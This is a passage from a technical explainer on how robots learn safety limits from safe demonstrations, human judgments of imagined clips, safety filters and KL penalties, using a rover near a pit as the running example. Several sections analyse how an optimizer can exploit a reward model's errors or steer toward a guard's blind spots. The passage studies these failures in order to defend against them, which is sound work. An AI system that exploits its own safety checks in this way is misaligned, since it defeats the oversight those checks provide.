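$$P(\text{danger}\mid\text{unused})=\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\,\big[(1-q)+q\times0.12^5\big]}$$

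The last column of the table uses the true pit penalty of 50, which the recordings don't reveal:

| Chance that the operator knew the shortcut | Chance that it is dangerous | Expected total of the short route |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | −17.1 |
| 90% | 9% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 2% | 7.0 |
| 10% | 1% | 7.4 |

The safe route scores 6, so the rover avoids the shortcut in the first two cases and takes it in the other two. All four cases use the same recordings and differ only in the assumption about the operator.

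More runs by the same operator add little evidence, because someone who doesn't know about the shortcut will never use it. Runs by different operators are more informative if the operators know different things. If five operators each record one run, and each has an independent 50% chance of knowing the shortcut, the probability of danger rises to about 16%, which is enough to keep the rover off the shortcut. Five operators trained from the same map would provide much weaker evidence.

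An operator can also know about a route but misjudge it. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, 2018) models people whose actions look poor but would make sense if the machine worked as they believed. Someone who wrongly believes that the rover can't climb a ramp will avoid a harmless ramp as consistently as a pit. Asking operators why they avoided a route would probably be easier than inferring the reason from their driving.

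An operator's detour suggests only a minimum for the hazard's penalty, even when the operator is fully informed. If the operator passes up a 2-point gain to avoid the hazard, the penalty is probably more than about 2 points, but the hazard could be a puddle worth −3 or a pit worth −50.

*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) uses more informative data to recover severity. A person sorts trajectories into groups such as good, bad and very bad, and states how far apart the groups should be. In one simulated task, where the hazards had penalties of 10 and 100, some of the sorted trajectories entered the hazards. A careful operator would not supply such trajectories.

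### When the exploration rule is known

A safety filter's behaviour is easier to interpret than a person's, because a programmer can read the filter's rule. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how to work backwards from a filter's correction to the obstacle that caused it.

Suppose a guard keeps a robot at least 2 metres from the centre of an obstacle. It computes $h$, the squared distance to the centre minus 4, and allows $h$ to fall by at most half at each step. The robot is at the 5-metre mark on a straight track. Its policy proposes moving 3 metres forward, and the guard cuts this to 1.19. The guard makes the smallest correction that satisfies its rule, so $h$ must have fallen by exactly half. If the obstacle is at $\theta$, then

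$$(\theta-6.19)^2-4=\tfrac12\big[(\theta-5)^2-4\big]$$

The solution ahead of the robot is $\theta=10$, so one correction is enough to locate the obstacle. The calculation requires the guard's rule, the obstacle's radius, and both the proposed and executed actions, so a team using this method has to record the proposals too. The guard must also have changed at least one action, since a run without corrections shows only that the robot didn't come close enough to trigger one.

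Nguyen and colleagues developed the method so that robots in a team could learn about obstacles from each other's movements, and tested it on four-legged robots. The method recovers the obstacle as it appears in the guard's map, so if the map puts the pit 2 metres too far to the left, the result will too. It also can't measure how dangerous the obstacle is, because the guard would make the same correction for a flower bed as for a pit of the same size.

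The meaning of an exclusion also depends on the rule that produced it. Labelling a setting unsafe just because SafeOpt hasn't certified it as safe would turn a lack of evidence into a false constraint.

### Learning limits from safe data in 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods extend the argument about higher-reward routes to more complicated robots. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) applies it to robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) don't need to know beforehand how the robot moves, because they train a model of its motion on safe expert recordings. They then randomly change the actions in short stretches of those recordings. If the model predicts that a changed stretch would have earned a higher reward than the expert's, they treat it as unsafe and train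 a neural network to recognise such behaviour.

They prove that a higher-scoring stretch must break a limit if the expert was optimal and the predictions are correct, but they don't expect either condition to hold exactly. If the model wrongly predicts flat ground where the pit is, the mistake probably helps, because the predicted route across the pit then scores well and the program has to infer a limit that accounts for why the expert avoided it.

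The method was more accurate than ICSDICE, an earlier method that also had access to recordings with possible violations. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe regions averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. In five tasks with simulated walking and running robots, it reduced violations by 35% to 97%. But in one task, a four-legged robot still spent about 15 of every 1,000 steps in a forbidden region, which would be far too many if that region were a pit. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues also assume that the reward is known. If it were learned from comparisons instead, errors in it would affect which imagined routes look better than the expert's.

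The learned limit may also fit only the robot that gave the demonstrations. A safe driver avoids both the pit and any state from which falling in is inevitable, such as travelling at full speed half a metre from the edge. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that a learner can't distinguish these states from the pit itself using safe demonstrations alone. They trained constraint models on about 200 demonstrations from each of two simulated cars, one agile and one sluggish. The forbidden region was larger for the sluggish car because that car needed more room to turn away from the obstacle. Forbidding these states is useful for the same car, but an agile robot given the sluggish car's limits would be needlessly cautious.

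Safe demonstrations don't help locate a hazard that no expert had a reason to approach. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) addresses this by choosing new start and goal positions that are close to the suspected unsafe region but probably safe. An expert travelling between them has to go around the region, and the detour helps show where its edge is.

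## Asking about imagined and near-boundary states

An expert who drives the rover around a suspected pit shows roughly where its edge is, but someone still has to make the drive. A judge can supply similar information without moving the rover. If a program shows the judge an imagined clip of the rover driving into the pit, the judge can mark it as unsafe, which gives the reward model the evidence that the safe recordings lack. Making the clip is hard because the program may have learned what the world looks like from recordings that contain no pits.

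### Composing the questions

Reddy and colleagues automated the process with ReQueST, which is short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It has five steps:

1. Record the machine moving around, and use the recordings to train a learned simulator, which predicts what would follow from an action. The simulator also estimates how likely any given trajectory is.
2. Compose four imagined trajectories, each with a different goal.
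3. Ask a person to label every move in them as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Refit the reward model, a group of neural networks, to all the labels so far.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.

A planner then controls the machine using the reward model and the simulator. The four goals in step 2 are:

- **Uncertainty.** The program looks for states where the networks disagree. If two networks put the chance that a state is unsafe at 90% and 10%, the disagreement measure is 0.37. If both put it at 50%, the measure is 0, although the average is the same.
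- **High predicted reward.** This finds behaviour that the reward model wrongly likes.
- **Low predicted reward.** This collects more examples of danger, which are usually rare in the data.
- **Novelty.** The program looks for trajectories far from those the person has already labelled.

For the rover, the search for high predicted reward is the most useful. With a pit weight of zero, the best-scoring imagined route goes through the pit, so the judge sees the route that a planner would later choose. The search for uncertainty could miss the pit, because networks trained on the same safe clips may all predict that it is harmless. The search for low predicted reward could miss it too, because the reward model doesn't penalize routes through pits.

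### How realistic a question has to be

To compose a trajectory $\tau$, the program solves

$$\tau_{\text{query}}=\arg\max_\tau\ J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

Here $J$ measures how well the trajectory meets its goal, $p$ is the simulator's estimate of how likely the trajectory is, and $\lambda$ is the realism weight. Suppose an ordinary drive past the pit has $J=1$ and $\log p=-5$, while a sudden jump into it has $J=4$ and $\log p=-45$. With $\lambda=0$ the program shows the jump. Above $\lambda=0.075$ it shows the ordinary drive, because the penalty for the jump's implausibility outweighs its higher $J$.

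ReQueST needed $\lambda=0$ in the navigation experiment, where agents trained on real runs never learned about a trap in the far corner. Each question was a single move from the starting corner of a unit square. A real move covers at most 0.01, so a realistic question could never have reached the trap. With $\lambda=0$, the program could place the end of the move anywhere. The simulated user could label any position, because every pair of coordinates is meaningful.

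Reddy and colleagues also tested ReQueST on Car Racing, a video game in which the goal is to drive over new stretches of road without leaving it. A state in this game is a small colour image, and most arrangements of pixels don't look like a road. Unrestricted questions were incomprehensible, even with a high realism weight. The best version started from a real recorded image and let the program choose only what happened next, limited to what was possible under the simulator, which corresponds to an infinite $\lambda$. The restriction did little harm because the car started from similar places in training and testing, so the program didn't need to invent strange situations.

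In Car Racing, ReQueST led to better driving than labelling real runs from either a planner or random driving. The real runs were repetitive and rarely left the road. ReQueST also did better than labelling random driving inside the simulator, so choosing which clips to label mattered as well as simulating them. When the researchers removed ReQueST's goals one at a time, driving suffered most without the search for low predicted reward, which produced clips of the car leaving the road as quickly as possible. These results come from three random seeds and used a script that labelled the images correctly.

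### Contractors in a simulated arena

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the script with people. The agent sees a simulated arena through a first-person camera and has to eat three apples, one behind a gate. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors steered the agent around for 8 hours each, 160 person-hours in total, with instructions to explore as thoroughly as possible without falling off. About 15,000 recordings from these sessions were used to train the simulator. Contractors then spent another 10 person-hours on reward sketches, which are curves drawn with a mouse to score each moment of an imagined clip. The first 500 clips showed random actions. For the next 200, the program searched for actions with a high or low predicted reward.

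A standard reinforcement learning agent, trained in the arena itself with the true reward, learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times first. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and the resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one apple, and it fell off in about half of its test runs.

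Contractors caused all the falls during ReQueST's training by mistake while making the recordings. Rahtz and colleagues didn't try very hard to prevent these mistakes, and expect that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. Even so, a twentieth of 900 is 45 falls, which would be a serious loss if the rovers were real.

Besides recording in the real arena, the researchers had to run the agent there to choose the reward model's settings, because tests on held-out sketches predicted the agent's performance poorly. They acknowledge that this wouldn't be possible in a real-world task. They also couldn't check the agent's safety in the learned simulator, because its pictures didn't stay coherent for a whole run or match the arena closely enough.

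### Playing inside the simulator

Someone who understands the task may find informative situations faster than an optimizer. In DROPJ, a method from July 2026, Kazantzidis and colleagues let a person drive inside the learned simulator, where they can crash as often as they like. For Car Racing, 10 imagined drives of about 30 seconds each were enough. The program cuts these drives into short clips and draws pairs of them. A person judges whether each clip in a pair is safe, then chooses the better one only if both are.

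The answers become labels for the usual cross-entropy loss. If only one clip is safe, it gets a label of 1 and the other gets 0. If both are safe, the preferred clip gets 0.75 instead of 1. If both are unsafe, they count as a tie and each gets 0.5.

A label of 0.75 limits the reward difference that an ordinary preference can produce. The loss for that pair is lowest when the model predicts a 75% chance of the recorded choice, which corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points. When a safe clip is paired with an unsafe one, the label is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so training keeps raising the safe clip's reward and lowering the unsafe one's. The push is also twice as strong when the model is undecided. This gives safety priority, but people's answers still don't determine how large the gap becomes. Two unsafe clips are labelled as a tie, so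 a rover scraping its wheel on the rim would tie with one at the bottom of the pit.

A real person answered the questions for DROPJ, for ReQueST and for several versions in between. The table shows how much answering each method needed to reach its best result in Car Racing:

| Source of clips | Kind of answer | Answers | Seconds per answer | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST's search | Labels | 3,675 | 1.66 | 102 |
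| Playing in the simulator | Labels | 2,205 | 1.66 | 61 |
| Playing in the simulator | Preferences | 500 | 7.09 | 59 |
| Playing in the simulator | Preferences, ties allowed | 500 | 7.36 | 62 |
| Playing in the simulator | Preferences with safety answers (DROPJ) | 500 | 7.88 | 66 |

The safety answers therefore added less than a second per question. Playing also took much less computation than ReQueST's search, which needed over 3 minutes for each clip, or about 4 hours for the 75 clips used for its best result. The 10 imagined drives took 5 minutes.

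Over 10 test drives per method, DROPJ's car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences, with or without ties. It also drove more slowly and scored significantly lower than the version with ties. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest using plain preferences for a race and DROPJ for a city centre. The significance tests compare the best model of each method, so they account for variation between drives but not between people or training runs.

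A second person's answers led to similar driving, with the car scoring about 2,086 and never touching the grass. A standard algorithm that learned in the game itself scored about 2,800 but spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

DROPJ tolerates careless answers about style much better than careless answers about safety. Corrupting 60% of the answers about pairs where both clips stayed on the road lowered the score slightly, and the car still almost always stayed on the road. But when 15% of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip were wrong, the car no longer drove safely.

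The designer can give each hazard its own label. In a harder version of the game with potholes and other cars, the car hit both more often when their labels were reduced from 1 to 0.98, but it almost never left the road. A label of 0.98 limits the reward difference to about 3.9 points. Hazards can also interact. Lowering only the label for other cars also made the car hit slightly more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them.

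### What a question about the edge can measure

People can also compare imagined clips of near-boundary states, which stop just short of a hazard. Suppose two clips are identical except that the rover passes 5 cm from the pit in one and 50 cm from it in the other, and 80% of judges prefer the wider pass. The Bradley–Terry model converts this into a reward difference of $\ln 4$, or about 1.4 points.

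This slope of about 0.03 points per centimetre contains little information about the fall. If the reward model extends it to 20 cm beyond the edge, the score drops by only another 0.8 points, while the true penalty is 50 points.

If judges prefer the wider pass because the rover might slip, the difference should be roughly

$$\Delta R=(p_{5}-p_{50})\times S$$

where $p_5$ and $p_{50}$ are the chances of falling in from each distance, as the judges see them, and $S$ is the severity of the fall. A difference of 1.4 fits a severity of 50 with a 2.8% difference in risk. It fits a severity of 500 with a 0.28% difference just as well.

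To separate the two, someone would have to measure the risk. If the rover's steering error has a standard deviation of 2.5 cm, it drifts at least 5 cm towards the pit about 2.3% of the time. If we ignore the tiny risk at 50 cm, the severity is 1.4 / 0.023, or about 61, close to the true value. But this works only if the judges assumed the same 2.3%, so they would need to see that number next to the clip.

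A penalty at the rim can keep the rover out of the pit even if the pit itself has none, but only if it is larger than the shortcut's advantage. A penalty that accurately reflects a small risk may be too small. Suppose the reward model subtracts 1.4 points once for crossing the rim. The short route then scores 8 − 1.4 = 6.6, still more than the safe route's 6, so the rover drives in.

The apple study avoided this problem by instructing contractors to exaggerate their scores. They had to give the lowest possible score as soon as the agent got too close to the edge, and could not use any score between that and zero. Avoiding the edge took priority over reaching an apple near it. This rule gives up some apples and harmless routes in exchange for a strong penalty near the edge.

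The boundary between safe and unsafe states depends on who is judging. The two people who answered DROPJ's questions disagreed on only 2% of the safety-related pairs that both answered, but many of the debatable clips showed the car close to the grass. The first person tended to mark these clips unsafe or skip them, while the second mostly accepted them. The car trained on the second person's answers drove near the grass slightly more often.

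Asking a judge about imagined states is better for locating a hazard's edge than for measuring how far the reward falls beyond it. In the navigation task, ReQueST searched for states where the reward model was uncertain, and it mostly found them around the borders of the goal and the trap. If the pit's edge lies somewhere along a 2-metre line, a judge who can see the edge could locate it to within 2 cm by answering seven yes-or-no questions about imagined positions, since each answer halves the remaining stretch.

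### A cup over a stone floor

Asking about near-boundary states works only if people can tell that the boundary is near. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens, and a moment later it can't be saved. A clip that stops just before the release looks like any other clip of a robot holding a cup, so a judge has no reason to rate it lower.

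The dangerous action is letting go of the cup, and the reward model can learn about it only from a clip that shows the release. The height of the cup and the tightness of the grip are poor substitutes as warning signs. The task often requires carrying a cup at shoulder height, and a penalty for height would teach the robot to drag it along the floor.

Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording the robot dropping plastic cups, hoping the simulator will generalise to porcelain. The simulator then only has to predict that a released cup falls, since the judge already knows that porcelain breaks on stone. This is probably the best use of minor accidents, because the way objects fall varies less between materials than the resulting damage does.

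They also suggest that the robot might never need the warning if it stays close to behaviour that people like, such as carrying the cup with the gripper closed. This may fail when the hazard is on the way to the goal. In another version of their arena, the agent had to avoid touching two blocks between it and the apples, so it needed a penalty for touching them.

### Judging a risky run that ended well

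It is also unclear what people are judging in near-boundary clips. Suppose the rover takes a shortcut with a 10% chance of ending in the pit, but reaches the goal in 4 steps. The clip's total reward is 8, compared with 6 for the safe route. A judge who looks only at what happened should prefer the lucky run 88% of the time.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* compares this with buying a lottery ticket, which is usually a bad decision even if the ticket wins. The paper's regret model scores the decisions instead:

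$$\text{regret}=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

$V^*(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ under the best policy, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same expectation if the robot takes action $a$ first. The safe route has no regret. The shortcut's expected value was 3 when the rover set off, so its regret is 6 − 3 = 3, and someone judging the decisions should prefer the safe route 95% of the time.

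The two kinds of judge therefore give opposite answers about the same pair of clips. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* suggests that people may be able to judge either way, and that training or question design may influence which they do. Its experiment with delivery vans favoured regret, but the result isn't conclusive because nothing in that task happened by chance.

Judging decisions is much better for safety. If a program fits a sum of rewards to these choices, the safe route must score 3 points more than the shortcut. The shortcut saves 4 steps, worth 2 points, so the risky stretch must carry a penalty of 5 points, which equals the 10% risk multiplied by the 50-point loss. The reward model learns this penalty without any clips of accidents.

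*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) shows that the program in this case learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which is how much worse an action is than the best one available, and not strictly a reward. If the approximation were perfect, using it as a reward would lead to the same best policies, but errors in it can push the robot to seek or avoid the end of a run. The advantage also depends on how the robot moves, so a penalty learned for dry ground may be too small after rain.

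Regret is calculated as if the robot will act perfectly afterwards. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue that people instead judge by what they believe the robot can do. They describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if people prefer it and the trained car can't drive precisely enough, the car may go over the edge.

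The same is true of the rover's shortcut. Two judges can agree completely about how bad the pit is and still prefer different routes, because they disagree about how likely the rover is to fall in. A judge who puts that chance at 10% should prefer the safe route 95% of the time. One who puts it at 1% values the shortcut at 7.5 and should prefer the shortcut 82% of the time.

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect people's choices. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared the same 15 pairs of clips, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious car more often than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small, and the third group didn't differ significantly from either. The analysis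 covered 138 people and included only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

If the effect is real, safe recordings may also lead judges to overestimate the rover's abilities, because they show only skilled, careful driving. Judges may then approve of passes that the rover can't reliably repeat. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling judges about the machine's known limitations.

Underestimating how well an agent controls its moves can also lower its return. In a simulated grid with cliffs, an agent that followed its policy exactly had an average return of 7.9 when the judge assumed it would, and 3.5 when the judge assumed half its moves would be random. When half the moves were random, the average return was −7.4 under the correct assumption and −8.5 under the assumption of perfect control. With 10% random moves, though, assuming perfect control worked better than the correct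 assumption.

### A simulator that has never seen the hazard

The main objection to asking about imagined states is that a simulator trained on safe recordings may show flat ground where the pit is. The judge then sees a quick run to the goal and approves it. This is worse than not asking, because the approval trains the reward model to favour the route, and a pessimistic method may stop treating the route as unfamiliar.

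The simulator might instead produce a blurry clip. In the apple study, the instructions were to score a clip zero if it was too blurry to follow, and DROPJ lets people skip such clips. Both rules make sense for ordinary glitches, but if the video blurs whenever the rover enters the pit, those clips get a score of zero or no label.

Most of the experiments don't test this objection, because the simulator had some knowledge of the hazard:

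- In the navigation task, the researchers wrote the rules of movement by hand, and the script knew where the trap was.
- In Car Racing, ReQueST's simulator learned from random driving, which could leave the road.
- For DROPJ, Kazantzidis and colleagues recorded 600 real drives in the basic game, mostly safe but with some deliberate mistakes. They say that the recordings should include past failures or controlled unsafe runs.

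Another of ReQueST's tests, on recognising handwritten digits, shows how much this can matter. The training task contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the final test only 0 to 4. ReQueST did well by asking about imagined examples of the missing digits, which it could generate because Reddy and colleagues had trained the image generator on all ten digits.

Rahtz and colleagues tested this directly in the apple study. They removed every recording that contained a fall, trained a new simulator on the rest, collected new sketches of its clips and trained new reward models. The agent's safety in the final tests didn't change significantly, nor did it when they removed the recordings in which the agent touched the blocks.

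This is good evidence that a simulator doesn't need accidents in its training data. The contractors could recognise the edge and gave the lowest score to anything too close to it, so the simulator had to show the edge convincingly but didn't have to show a fall.

It had plenty of material for this, since the contractors had been instructed to visit the edges and look at everything from many angles. They fell partly because they explored so thoroughly, and removing the falls left their safe visits to the edge in the data. Recordings from operators who keep a rover 2 metres from every pit would contain no such views, so they would be a much harder test.

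The result also covers only hazards that people can recognise. An edge is easy to see in a picture, but if a patch of soft ground looked like the rest, the simulator would model it as firm and the judge would not notice the hazard.

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) takes a more cautious approach to asking about imagined states. In its algorithm, Sim-OPRL, people also compare simulated runs, and the algorithm searches for runs that might turn out to be very good. But its treatment of the simulator is pessimistic, so it avoids situations that the recordings cover poorly. That makes the questions more trustworthy and leaves the pit out of them. To avoid the pit, the final policy has to rely instead on a penalty for actions with uncertain results.

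More answers can't compensate for a poor simulator. For questions about recorded runs, Pace and colleagues bound the regret by the sum of two terms. One shrinks as people answer more questions, and the other depends on how well the recordings determine what each action does. Asking about imagined runs instead does not correct the simulator's errors.

A team with only distant recordings therefore needs to record the hazard from closer up before it starts asking questions. For a machine near a cliff, Kazantzidis and colleagues propose treating the states close to the edge as the unsafe ones and recording them under controlled conditions. The team could drive the rover slowly up to the pit on a tether with its camera running.

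## Restricting the optimizer to familiar behaviour

If nobody can show the judges a pit, real or imagined, the team can leave the reward model as it is and limit the optimizer instead. The pit weight stays at zero. To keep the rover out of pits, the team can leave a guard on, subtract points for unfamiliar behaviour, or have a person check the rover's driving after each short round of optimization.

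### Leaving the guard on

As long as the guard works, the pit weight doesn't matter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a perfect guard, which blocks every action after which the robot might be unable to avoid a failure and allows all others. If the guard is on during both training and use, the robot never fails, and any learning algorithm that converges finds the best safe policy for the reward it maximises. For the rover, that policy is the 8-step route, even if the reward model gives the pit +50.

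Training with the guard on matters because a planner that ignores the guard can get stuck at the edge of the pit, proposing the same blocked move until the battery runs out. A policy trained with the guard on learns that repeating a blocked move earns no reward. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) relies on the same effect, and its policies learn strategies that avoid needless overrides.

Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect guards on a simulated car. The first simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still stop safely. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and the car earned at least as much reward as it did with unguarded methods. The second relied on a learned estimate of danger and allowed some violations, though fewer than the unguarded methods. The first guard needs a simulator that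 includes the hazard and a safe state to fall back on. Stopping can be that state for a car, but not for a fixed-wing aircraft, which has to keep moving to stay up.

### Pressing against the guard

The guard rarely has to intervene while the operators are recording, because they avoid the pit too. Suppose it misses 1% of unsafe proposals, and the operators make two such proposals in 1,000 runs. The expected number of falls is 0.02, so the guard looks flawless. An optimizer with a pit weight of zero makes an unsafe proposal on every run, so with the same guard the expected number of falls in 1,000 runs is 10.

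Even this assumes that the guard's misses are random. If the guard consistently fails to detect the pit from one angle, a policy that happens to approach from that angle scores 8 instead of 6, and training reinforces the approach. Training can therefore steer the policy towards the cases the guard misses.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied a reward that pulls a robot past a limit. They trained a simulated quadcopter to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. Some policies trained behind a guard that replaced unsafe actions with the nearest safe ones. These policies also lost points for each correction, in proportion to the squared difference between the proposed and executed actions. The highest possible return was 250:

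| Training | Return with the guard | Return without the guard |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Guard, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Guard, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Guard, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |

The policy from the first row flew worse with the guard than without it, because the guard repeatedly stopped it from crossing the limit, which made the flight jerky. On a real quadcopter, training with the guard raised the average return over five flights from 263.5 to 316.1. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) warns that frequent interventions can also carry a robot far from its intended path.

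The correction penalty is useful for the rover because it adds information that the comparisons lack. If the guard has the pit's location, every proposal it blocks lowers the score for driving toward the pit. With a penalty of 10, the simulated quadcopter flew about as well without the guard as with it. But every policy broke the limits once the guard was off, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against removing the guard.

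### Guards that treat the unfamiliar as unsafe

A programmer can write a guard for a pit that is on the map. For hazards that nobody listed, some recent guards use a learned simulator. In the original version, from *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), the simulator compresses camera images into a short list of numbers $z$ and predicts how they change after each action. A classifier gives each $z$ a safety margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative for a failure. The guard then computes

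$$V(z)=\min\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\big\}$$

where $z'$ is the predicted result of action $a$. $V$ is the smallest margin the robot would reach if it did its best to stay safe. If an action would make $V$ too low, a fallback policy takes over.

A simulator can be badly wrong about places it has no data on. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a simulator whose data included no recordings of a car entering a certain forbidden region. When they simulated the car driving in, the simulated car jumped to a safe place outside. Their safety filter, UNISafe, adds five to ten networks that each predict the next $z$, and it counts a step as a failure if the networks disagree by more than a threshold.

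The first test of UNISafe used a simulated car and 1,000 recordings, none of which entered the forbidden region. UNISafe wrongly accepted about 5% of unsafe states and refused about 7% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 made the guard accept more than half of the unsafe states.

In a second test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle. With only safe recordings, UNISafe's average accuracy on safe and unsafe states was 84%, while the guard without the disagreement rule did no better than guessing. Adding ten random drives, a few of which may have hit the obstacle, raised UNISafe's accuracy to 93%. The safe recordings were unusually informative because the car drove at random until a collision was about to become unavoidable. If operators always kept 2 metres away from a pit, the guard would probably refuse everything closer than that.

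Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm that pulls blocks from a Jenga tower. UNISafe learned from 720 recordings, including 90 failures. They then replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. With UNISafe on, the tower fell in 8% of the replays, compared with 82% for a guard without the disagreement rule. However, the replayed sequences were fixed, so this test doesn't show how well UNISafe would hold up against an optimizer that searches for gaps in the guard.

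In a simulated block-pulling task, a trained policy failed in 41% of runs without a guard and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe overrode about 38% of the policy's actions, and the share of unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%. With a guard trained only on successful runs, the closest case to a team with all-safe recordings, the policy still failed in 28% of runs.

The networks may all make the same mistake, as an ensemble of reward models can, and the disagreement rule then fails to detect the hazard. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even in situations that look familiar. They suggest the robot halt and ask for help if even its fallback action leads somewhere unfamiliar.

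Later work tries to correct such errors during use. *When World Models Lie* (2026) measures how wrong the simulator's recent predictions were and has the guard plan for the worst state within that margin of error. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) tests a broadly similar guard on a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot that had to avoid obstacles.

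### What a guard's error rate promises

Conformal calibration is a way of setting a guard's threshold so that its error rate has a statistical guarantee. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, use it to limit the chance that the guard accepts a dangerous action. The program scores $n$ recorded dangerous actions and picks a threshold that only a small share of them would get past. To promise a miss rate of at most $\delta$, it needs

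$$n\ge\frac1\delta-1$$

Guaranteeing that at most 1% of hazards are missed requires at least 99 recorded dangerous actions, which a careful team doesn't have. UNISafe calibrates its threshold on familiar recordings instead, so its guarantee limits how often it flags familiar behaviour as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses a hazard.

The guarantee also applies to each dangerous proposal, not to a whole day of driving. If a policy makes 100 independent dangerous proposals, each with a 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one accident is 63%. The guarantee holds only if new dangerous actions come from the same source as the recorded ones, and a policy that has learned to exploit a particular weakness in the guard breaks this condition.

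A guard can meet its safety guarantee and still block so many actions that the robot is useless. Mootz and colleagues measure this by sorting recorded actions into cells of similar situations. If a cell contains both safe and dangerous actions, a guard that makes one decision per cell must block all of them to block the dangerous ones. If 200 of 1,000 safe actions are in such mixed cells, blocking every recorded danger means blocking at least 20% of the safe actions. In a simulated navigation task, a separate image encoder trained only on safety labels produced the least mixing, and the robot reached the most goals with it.

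A fixed guard also never allows the robot more freedom than it had during recording. The optimizer can combine permitted actions into better routes, but it can't use actions the guard blocks. An arm limited to 0.2 metres per second near a table edge still has that limit after a year without an accident. If the guard blocks everything unfamiliar, the robot can't cross a sound new bridge until someone records a crossing and retrains the guard.

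### A penalty for leaving the data

Instead of blocking unfamiliar behaviour, a program can make it expensive. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_0$, usually an imitation of the recordings, and the optimizer solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the reference policy's:

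$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

For a single decision, the best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the rover chooses once between the safe route and the short one. The operators never took the short route, but a neural network that imitates them rarely gives an option exactly zero probability, so say it gives this one 0.1%. The table shows how often the optimized rover drives into the pit:

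| Penalty weight λ | Pit weight 0 (short route leads by 2) | Pit weight +8 (leads by 10) | Pit weight +50 (leads by 52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 96% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.15% | 0.7% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.12% | 0.3% | 15% |

The rover takes the short route more than half the time once the lead exceeds about 6.9λ. For any fixed λ, a large enough reward error outweighs the penalty, and this weakness underlies Fluri and colleagues' theorem on regularised optimization. Even the 0.7% in the top left corner means about one wrecked rover every 140 trips. If a programmer sets the short route's reference probability to exactly zero, no finite error can outweigh the penalty, but giving every unrecorded route zero probability would also ban the harmless ones.

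A strong penalty also limits real improvements, because it treats real and false gains the same way. Suppose the operators took a smoother route 10% of the time, and that route is truly worth 1 point more. With λ = 1, the optimized rover takes it 23% of the time, and with λ = 5, only 12%.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses four small grid tasks to test whether any penalty weight ranks the truly best policy above both the frozen safe policy and the one that exploits the reward. With a KL penalty on visited states, two of the tasks had no such weight in any of ten runs.

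### Actions or visited states?

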